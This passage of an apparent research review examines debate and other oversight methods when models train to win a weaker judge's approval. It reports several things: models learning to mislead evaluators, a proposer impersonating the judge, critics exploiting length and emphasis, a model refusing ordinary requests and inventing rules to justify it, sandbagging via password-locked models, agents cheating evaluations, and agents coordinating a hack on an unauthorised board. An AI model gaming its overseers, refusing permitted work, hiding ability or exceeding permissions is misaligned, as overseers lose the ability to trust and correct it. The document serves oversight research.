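| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, half with false beliefs | 57.6% | 48.8% |

All four studies that compared debate with consultancy found that debate led by 9 to 10 points, although their tasks and judges were very different. Debate's advantage over a judge without the debate varies much more, from about 34 points to slightly below zero.

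Access to information accounts for most of that range. Debaters helped most when they could read the whole story and the judge couldn't read any of it, and least when the judge could read it too. Parrish and colleagues' null result is therefore compatible with the later successes. Better arguments probably wouldn't have changed the outcome of the earlier experiments, since a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality.

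Verified quotations also made the task easier for judges in the hidden-story experiments. Early debates between people, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, had no verified evidence. In informal written debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving a precise answer and steer the discussion away from weak points, so the researchers turned to more structured formats. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same concern. Carro and colleagues' judges had no verified evidence either, and they were far less accurate after debates than the judges in the hidden-story experiments.

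They were also less experienced. Khan and colleagues' judges practised for weeks, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* the more accurate half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates. Good judges don't guarantee that debate will help, since Parrish and colleagues also selected theirs for accuracy and saw no benefit. But average results from skilled judges may overstate how much debate would help people with less time or training.

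None of these experiments isolates a gap in skill between judges and debaters. Researchers at New York University tried to create such a gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about the output of code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they stopped after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Judging debates in which the dishonest side argues badly isn't a useful test of how people would cope with a capable liar.

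### How far the rising trend applies to people

Of the six experiments described here that used human judges and questions with correct answers, only *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* varied the strength of the debaters. It compared GPT-4 with human debaters and found no significant difference. Khan and colleagues' rising curve comes entirely from model judges, because their human judges saw only the strongest debater.

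Two studies had human judges assess AI debates about QuALITY stories. Judges were 78% accurate in one study, which used GPT-4 debaters, and 88% accurate in the other, by Khan and colleagues, which used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. The stronger debater may have caused some of that rise. But Khan and colleagues also used different questions, a different format and judges they had selected, any of which could account for the ten-point difference.

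The stories may also be too easy to show much further improvement. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 88%, close to the 89% that people with the full text had reached on QuALITY's hard questions, although the ceiling is probably higher for the clearer questions in this experiment. A better test would give the same judges harder questions, argued by debaters at several skill levels. The test would no longer need human experts as the strong side, because current models can out-argue elite human debaters in writing, at least on policy. It would still need models that defend wrong answers as capably as right ones, and none of the AI debaters in these human experiments had been trained to win a judge's approval in debate.

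## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's approval

Most of the debate results that improved with stronger debaters came from prompting and light selection rather than training. Training is a harder test because when a misleading phrase wins the judge's approval on one problem, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use it on other problems. After hundreds of updates, a rare trick can appear in almost every answer. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and found that the judge's verdicts improved, but their judge was far more capable than the debaters.

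### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how approval and quality diverge as optimisation continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a smaller reward model and recorded both scores. They found a pattern they call overoptimization, in which the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

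Two formulas fit the true score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The gain in the true score is:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With best-of-N selection, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

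Measured by KL divergence, Khan and colleagues applied little optimization pressure. Their best-of-16 selection gives a divergence of about 1.8, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to best-of-60,000, or about 10. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare selection with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

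They also trained models of two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger model performed better overall but gained less from training. For both models, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same, which is mild evidence that capability alone doesn't speed up exploitation. However, the experiment compared only two sizes, and these were 2022 models that did not reason before answering.

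Larger reward models and more labels raised true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. Dropping the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation.

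### Wrong answers that people find convincing

People might notice tricks that work on a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about QuALITY stories and defended its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning, using a stand-in for human approval as the reward. For the stories, the stand-in was a reward model trained on either general chatbot preferences or people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY. For the programs, it was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

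Real people then judged the answers. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the verdicts a great deal:

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
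| Wrong verdicts | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The abstract's figure of 24.1% for the stories is in percentage points. In relative terms, approval of wrong answers rose by 59%.

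With the task-specific reward, wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 percentage points, but approval rose by only 6. If the model's correctness did not change, people must have rejected more correct answers as well as approving more wrong ones. The additional rejections of correct answers come to about 5 in every 100 answers judged. Training apparently made it harder for people to recognise correct answers, in addition to making them more likely to believe wrong ones.

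Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, the story model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model learned to write less readable code that passed the tests people tended to run. Because the models were small and the evaluators were short of time, this is a test of consultancy under training rather than of superhuman persuasion.

### A trained critic and a frozen judge

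In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether training an opponent as well would prevent such exploitation. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the capability gap opened during the run.

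The same model played both proposer and critic. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic replied with a short critique. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer with the judge alone, and with an automatic checker that had access to the true answers.

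| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

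With a critic, this behaviour did not become dominant, and the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer. Kenton and colleagues consider this longer correlation more important than the 2-point higher peak in accuracy, because an overseer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the reported statistics make it appear. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The 45% figure for the recovered gap depends on a single run with true answers, which sets the ceiling. If the ceiling were at the lower end of its estimated range, 75.9%, the same improvement would close about two thirds of the gap.

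The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less training to win the judge's approval by any given step, which could explain some of the delay in exploitation. It probably doesn't explain all of the delay, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held. A run with the judge alone at the same slow pace would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

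### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to attack, because it received more reward whenever the proposer lost.

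In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject the solution. They accept that a critic may lie, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, and the critic's job is to make that answer withstand the strongest attack. They are worried because these critiques often persuaded the judge through emphasis instead of substance.

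The critic did far more damage when its critiques had no word limit. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer, it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced, but even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error.

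Persuading the judge was also a bottleneck when the critic had every reason to be truthful. In a separate test, the researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may not have changed them readily enough, so a more capable critic would not necessarily have led to better verdicts.

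### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To widen the capability gap, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this weakened judge sooner than the standard one. A critique helped the weakened judge, and a rebuttal from the proposer helped it further, though the rebuttal did not help the standard judge. With both, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone.

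Rebuttal did better here than in experiments without training, but the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, perhaps because the two sides now disagreed about something specific.

The researchers also instructed the players to work against the overseer. They told the proposer to give wrong final answers. It did so at first, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution, but training soon overrode the prompt, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary instructions. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was roughly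 unchanged.

The researchers call this a mild test. A prompt doesn't give a model any lasting reason to resist, and solving the problem was the easier way to earn the reward. A model that set out to defeat oversight might not give up so readily.

### When accuracy rises but verdicts get worse

In another 2026 experiment, a model's answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse during the same training run. The researchers trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. The judge was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and with it the proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on the true answers.

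In the four-turn version, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. In some debates it first agreed that the solution was correct, then condemned it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as strong as the debaters showed the same trend, but more slowly.

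The proposer could still improve because training compared each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later only 12% and 2%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, but training still favors correct solutions because the judge is six times as likely to accept them as wrong ones. If the critic wins almost every time, the judge accepts so few solutions of either kind that the difference between the two rates is small. This may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

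The accuracy gains are weak evidence for debate. The plotted results come from one random seed, and the researchers worked more on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and the limit of 768 tokens per response had artificially weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recovering ability that the limit had suppressed.

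### Does best-of-N selection predict the result of training?

Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers want to test protocols with selection first. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, built such a test in 2026. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct.

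From these scores, the researchers calculated which solution would win if each side chose its best from a given number of attempts. If the judge ranks a solution $r$-th from the bottom among 50, the probability that best-of-$n$ selection picks it is:

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

A single random draw picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time, and best-of-20 picks it 33% of the time. Increasing the number of draws can strengthen the proposer or the critic separately without generating new text.

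On ten programming problems, picking whichever of 20 solutions the judge alone favored most raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, however, the same method with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal mathematical proofs, adding a critic helped but adding a rebuttal hurt, and giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate. The main experiment covered only 28 questions across the three tasks, all chosen because Sonnet often failed them.

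Choosing stronger critiques made almost no difference overall. It helped on some programming problems where a better critic could find an input that broke the program, but not on those where even the best critic failed to find one. Arcadia Alignment concludes that an ordinary prompted critic was enough on most of its questions.

Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their preliminary training runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic. The results may differ because best-of-20 selection applies less optimization pressure than a long training run. Selection may never find the arguments that get past a fixed critic, while long training has time to find and repeat them. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has started to exploit the prompted critic.

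Selection has some support as a substitute for reinforcement learning, since Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the optimised score and the true score under both. However, exploitation seems to spread easily between questions, and selection can't measure this because it treats each question separately. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap between rewards on training and held-out problems for a model trained on the judge's verdicts than for one trained on true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

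A protocol that fails under best-of-N selection is therefore a poor candidate for training, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will still work when models are trained with it. The same caution applies to Khan and colleagues' rising curve.

### Judges that solve the problem first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play without debate, in which one model both writes answers and judges them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged which of its answers were correct, and then trained on those verdicts with direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

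Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, its accuracy before training was about 84% and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't be larger than the model's error rate. A more capable model therefore leaves less room for exploitation on the same problems.

The errors also fooled other judges. A 14-billion-parameter model accepted 77% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 57% before training. When three judges from different model families all had to accept an answer, an average of 65% of wrong answers still got through. Training against all three at once didn't solve the problem, because the model learned to satisfy all of them.

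Changing the order of the judge's work was much more effective. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and approved that answer only if the two matched. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

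This safeguard's weakness is that the judge must be able to solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, because Zhou let it reason and prevented the model in training from doing so. On harder programming problems, committing to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse. Debate is supposed to help weak overseers, who are in a much worse position than an overseer who can already solve the task.

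### Judges that reason, and a false standard of truth

Many tasks have no reference answer to check responses against, so researchers often use a stronger judge as the standard. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. They then trained three small models to earn high scores from these judges on a broad mix of user requests.

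When judges of any size scored without reasoning, the models trained with them kept earning higher scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the models they trained also earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

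One of these models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, refused ordinary requests, invented rules to justify the refusals and praised its own conduct in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The same model beat its comparison system about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a public benchmark, where a different model, GPT-4.1, was the judge. gpt-oss-120b was still fooled after the researchers added warnings about this behaviour to its instructions.

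The problem was hard to predict from the judges' accuracy before training. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did, but the two had very different effects on training. A short run would not have revealed the problem either, because the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

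For the next step in debate training, Kenton and colleagues suggest that researchers could use a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without clear answers. Liu and colleagues' experiment had such a judge, and it gave its highest scores when the responses were useless, so someone would also have to read the responses.

### Which protocols held up, and for how long

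| Protocol | Result under training or selection | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, Kenton and colleagues | Reward rose while accuracy and verdicts got worse | Frozen, weaker judge |
| Trained critic, Kenton and colleagues | Verdicts held for much longer; accuracy kept its peak | Critiques of at most 150 words |
| Trained critic without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues | Critic exploited the judge; accuracy collapsed | Preliminary runs |
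| Prompted critic, Arcadia Alignment | Critic removed the fall in accuracy on programming | Best-of-20 selection, ten problems |
| Judge that solves first, Zhou | Almost no wrong answers accepted | Two rounds; judge can solve the problems |
| Reasoning judge, Liu and colleagues | High scores for useless responses | Up to 1,200 steps |

When the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, the safeguard with the best evidence so far is a critic that has a strict length limit and trains alongside the proposer. That evidence comes from one kind of task, and Kenton and colleagues give the length of their runs only as percentages, so it isn't clear how much training the protocol can withstand. The experiment with Qwen3 debaters suggests another safeguard, denying the critic the last word, but the researchers had not yet tested this. When the judge can solve the problem itself, the stronger protection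 appears to be making it commit to an answer first.

All of these protocols also need an independent check. Developers can mix in problems with known answers, keep those answers out of the reward, and watch whether the judge's verdicts on those problems become less accurate. Zhou, and separately Kenton and colleagues, detected exploitation this way. A model could still learn to exploit the judge on tasks without known answers, and this check would not reveal it.

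Even in the successful debate runs, oversight did not improve as the model grew stronger. As the model in training overtook its judge, the verdicts at best stayed about as accurate as before, and without a critic they got worse. Researchers can't separate the effect of the model's ability from that of its practice at winning approval in a single run, because both increase with every training step. Separating them would require training debaters of several sizes against the same frozen judge for the same amount of time, which none of these debate experiments did.

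## Whether the trend depends on models that do not try to defeat oversight

The proposers that exploited their judges in 2026 had trained against those judges for many steps, whereas the debaters behind Khan and colleagues' rising curve had never trained against a judge. This difference suggests that the curves may have risen because the models in those experiments had no reason to defeat the oversight, or no chance to learn how, even if the truth is no easier to defend.

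### The argument

To exploit a judge, a model needs the skill to produce errors that the judge misses. It also needs a motive, which could be a goal of its own or a reward for approval, and an opportunity, such as enough attempts to discover which errors get through. When a model becomes more capable, its correct answers and honest arguments improve immediately, but it will not use any new ability to deceive until it has both a motive and an opportunity. Experiments on models that lack either one could therefore find that oversight improves with capability, even if it would not for models that have both.

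Oversight results that improve as models grow stronger are weak evidence about models with the skill, motive and opportunity to defeat oversight. Concluding that results will start to decline once models have all three requires the further premise that the dishonest side gains more from added skill than the honest side when both use it fully.

Several researchers concede that the trend may depend on models that do not try to defeat oversight. Khan and colleagues write that training on human feedback had given their debaters a propensity for honesty, and that debate may not suit deceptive models. This propensity could also distort their main measurement. If developers train each new model harder to be honest, newer models may argue for wrong answers with less conviction, and the correct side's advantage will grow even if the truth is no easier to defend. Arnesen and colleagues' result partly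 answers this concern, because they rewarded their debater equally for winning with right and wrong answers and the judge still became more accurate.

Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters argue against each other in earnest. They note that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge, but they don't study that problem. Kenton and colleagues leave to later work whether debate training can cope with misalignment that a model has learned, rather than misalignment that comes from a prompt.

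The table sets out what some of the main experiments gave the supervised model.

| Experiment | Reason to mislead the overseer | Chance to learn how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | None | None; the labels were fixed | PGR rose with student size |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Prompt to defend a wrong answer | Selection from a few dozen arguments at most | Accuracy rose with debater strength |
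| Engels and colleagues, Mafia | Prompt to play the deceiver | None | The players hunting the deceiver gained faster |
| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Reward for winning | Training against a more capable judge | Accuracy rose |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, judge alone | Reward for approval | Long training against a weaker judge | Verdicts got worse |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, trained critic | Reward for winning | Long training against a weaker judge | Verdicts held for much longer |

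Only the last two rows combine a weaker judge with training against it. The run with the judge alone turned out as the explanation predicts. The run with a critic fits the bolder conclusion less well, because it used the same reward and the same weak judge but did not show the same decline.

### A turning point that early data cannot reveal

An invented example shows why the early experiments can't settle the matter. Let $s$ be the strength of the debaters in rating points, and let the correct side's advantage over the incorrect side be:

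$$A(s) = 0.5\,s - 1.2\,\max(0,\; s-400)$$

Up to a strength of 400, each extra point adds half a point to the correct side's advantage. Beyond 400, the debaters start to find errors that the judge misses, and each extra point removes 0.7 points of advantage. The rating formula converts the advantage into judge accuracy.

| Debater strength | Correct side's advantage | Judge accuracy | Accuracy if there were no turn |
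|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 64% | 64% |
| 400 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 600 | 60 | 59% | 85% |
| 800 | −80 | 39% | 91% |

Above a strength of about 686, the judge would be less accurate than a coin toss. A researcher who tested debaters only up to 400 would get the same data whether or not accuracy later turned down. Testing more questions in that range would give a more precise estimate of the rise, but no information about what comes after it. For comparison, Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 debaters built on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were only about 200 points apart.

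A gradual turn would give researchers some warning. If the advantage were $s - s^2/800$, it would also peak at 200 points when $s$ is 400, but accuracy would climb from 50% to 70% over the first 200 points of strength and only to 76% over the next 200. Researchers would see the slowdown, although they might blame it on the questions becoming too easy. But they can't count on a gradual turn, because in Pan and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the outcome designers wanted usually fell abruptly when it fell at all.

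The trend might also change direction for reasons unrelated to the debaters' strength. Two debaters could have the same rating, one because it finds better evidence and the other because it learned the judge's weaknesses in training. A graph of accuracy against rating would mix the two, so researchers would need separate curves for debaters with and without this training.

The example is not evidence of a real downturn, because anyone can draw one just past the end of any rising curve. The case for expecting a downturn has to come from how models behave when they have a reason to get around their overseers.

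### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

A student that learns from fixed labels can't test what its supervisor will approve, but it could still behave worse on questions that the supervisor doesn't understand. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, where they looked for it in students with conflicting goals.

Yang and colleagues used harmlessness as the main goal. A weak model learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of chatbot replies which reply in each pair was less harmful, then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train a stronger model, the student. The researchers trained each student on these labels alone, and also with a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, they rewarded the student for favouring the more harmful reply even more strongly whenever it already preferred that reply. In a more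 realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

They then took the test questions that a student had answered correctly without the second goal and incorrectly with it. The deception score is the share of these lost answers that the strong model knows and the weak model does not:

$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost answers known to the strong model but not the weak one}}{\text{all lost answers}}$$

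An answer counts as known if a model trained on correct labels gives it a probability of at least 75%. If a student loses 100 correct answers because of the second goal, and 40 of them are known, the score is 0.40.

The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT with 6.7 billion parameters. Scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, especially under the smallest supervisor. The score rose as the student became more capable and fell as the supervisor improved, with the other model held fixed. The pattern was similar when Yang and colleagues gave students only the weak model's choice between two replies, without its probabilities, and when they added more capable models such as Mistral 7B. Most students still judged harmlessness more accurately than their supervisors, so an overseer looking only at average accuracy would have concluded that weak-to-strong generalization had succeeded.

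"Deception" is a strong word for this result. A stronger student knows more answers that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its mistakes will fall on those questions by chance. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the deception score grew faster than the share of such questions in the test. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

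But there may be a simpler reason for mistakes to collect in the supervisor's blind spots. A weak model's labels are least reliable on questions it doesn't know, so they do the least to counteract the second goal there. Mistakes would then collect on those questions even if the student had no idea which ones they were. The test for what the strong model knows also uses a different copy, trained on correct labels. The student itself may have favoured the right answer by only 51% to 49%, in which case a small push was enough to change it.

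The score can also rise while the damage shrinks, because it is a proportion. A student that loses 30 answers, 15 of them unknown to the supervisor, scores 0.50. That is worse than the 0.40 scored by the student in the earlier example, which lost 100 answers, 40 of them unknown to the supervisor.

Yang and colleagues tried two ways to lower the score. Training students only on labels that the weak supervisor got right and was confident about did not lower it. They see this as a hint that students can infer what their supervisors know, though such labels also provide no supervision in areas the supervisor doesn't know. Placing an intermediate model between supervisor and student consistently lowered the score, but only partly.

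Whatever the mechanism, the experiment supports the modest version of the argument. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors in Burns and colleagues' work, where students had only one goal. When students had two conflicting goals, a wider capability gap between student and supervisor meant that more of the resulting loss in performance occurred where the supervisor couldn't notice it.

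### Agents that worked on their scoring

More recent evidence comes from evaluations of AI agents, where the overseer is often a program that scores their work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the evaluation or uses methods the task forbids.

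The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates how long a software task would take a human if the model has a 50% success rate on tasks of that length. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. An overseer that relied on the scores without checking for cheating would have badly misjudged the model.

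One model's cheating rate is not enough to establish how cheating changes with capability, and METR says such rates also depend on prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change any conclusions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how a large number of OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July on a message board that nobody had authorised. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. Within hours they found a general way to cheat on their evaluation, then spent days working together to make the scorer accept the results.

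These agents had the skill and opportunity to get around oversight, and the prospect of a high score was apparently enough to make them try. This makes it hard to argue that current models don't attempt it. However, the agents could run code and act on their surroundings, whereas a debater can only write an argument that an opponent gets to answer. The incident is therefore much weaker evidence about how a debate between capable models would turn out than about what such models will attempt.

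### Debaters that keep quiet

Debate depends on each debater trying to expose flaws in the other's argument. If both debaters instead tried to keep the judge misled, the critic could concede a false claim or attack only trivial points, and the judge would see an ordinary debate with no serious objection.

The reward discourages collusion between the debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the proposer's and the critic's rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for format and length, so the two cannot both earn more by cooperating. A critic that ignores a fatal error gives up reward. Two debaters that only maximize reward therefore gain nothing by colluding in a single debate, and a model would collude only if it had a goal that outweighed winning.

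A model with such a goal could also keep training from removing that goal, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose training compares eight critiques of the same solution, and the critic mentions a certain kind of flaw in 1% of its attempts. About 8% of these groups will contain a critique that mentions the flaw, and training will soon reinforce such critiques. If the critic mentions the flaw once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 will contain such a critique, and one may never occur in training.

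Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that this kind of resistance is possible, although they had to train it into the models. The models learned to hold back on particular tasks and then resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out the ability. The paper lists debate among the safety methods this behaviour could undermine.

Most debate experiments use two copies of one model, which would make collusion easier. Copies with the same goal could predict each other's actions without communicating. Using an unrelated model as the critic would reduce this risk, but the two sides would no longer be guaranteed to be equally strong.

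None of the debate experiments described so far tested for collusion. The agents in the July incident coordinated without permission, but they shared a goal, whereas debaters have opposing rewards. METR also mentions incidents outside debates, reported by OpenAI, in which a model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Researchers could test for collusion inside debates by giving critics solutions with known errors. They would first reward a critic simply for classifying solutions as right or wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did in a side experiment. If the same critic then failed to mention errors in debates that it could evidently recognise, and did so more often as it became stronger, that would be a warning sign, though not proof, because explaining an error is harder than noticing it.

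### Reasons to doubt a downturn

The argument for a downturn is weakest where the judge has help. A judge working alone doesn't improve as the proposer learns to exploit it, but in debate the critic becomes more capable too. Whether this is enough to prevent a downturn depends on which side gains more. In three of Engels and colleagues' games, the prompt gave one model a motive to deceive or evade the other, yet the overseeing side gained more from general ability than its opponent did in all but the backdoor game.

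Prompting a model to pursue a goal is a poor test of how it would act if it really had that goal, though. Engels and colleagues caution that a simulated escape is very different from a real one. They also found that weaker and stronger models used similar strategies in that game, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more often. Future models might win more often if they thought of better strategies.

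Kenton and colleagues found that training overrode prompts to mislead the judge. This is encouraging for a similar reason, but solving the problem is a less attractive way to earn reward when tasks are harder. A proposer that can solve 80% of its problems can gain from deception only on the other 20%, while one that can solve only 20% can gain from it on 80%. The difficulty of the task, as well as any lasting goal the model has, may therefore give it a motive to exploit the judge.

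For weak-to-strong training, the equivalent threat is a student that knows the answers and withholds them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such students by training models with 7 billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

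Training on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on some subjects also unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

A weak overseer may be unable to write good examples, so the more relevant test used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B, as in other weak-to-strong experiments, but often did far worse than they could with the password. Adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this casts doubt on safety evaluations that use an older model's answers to bring out a newer model's abilities.

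Reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's programming ability when its visible answers were already fairly good. It did worse in mathematics, because the model being imitated was so poor that there were rarely correct solutions to reinforce.

Weak labels can draw out ability that a student hides, which counts against the idea that weak-to-strong generalization would fail as soon as a student stopped cooperating. But researchers had trained these models to follow a simple rule, and the models were not trying to preserve it. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their strong models had just been trained on the task, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. In a small artificial task, models trained from the start to hide their ability needed two to four times as many examples before they showed it.

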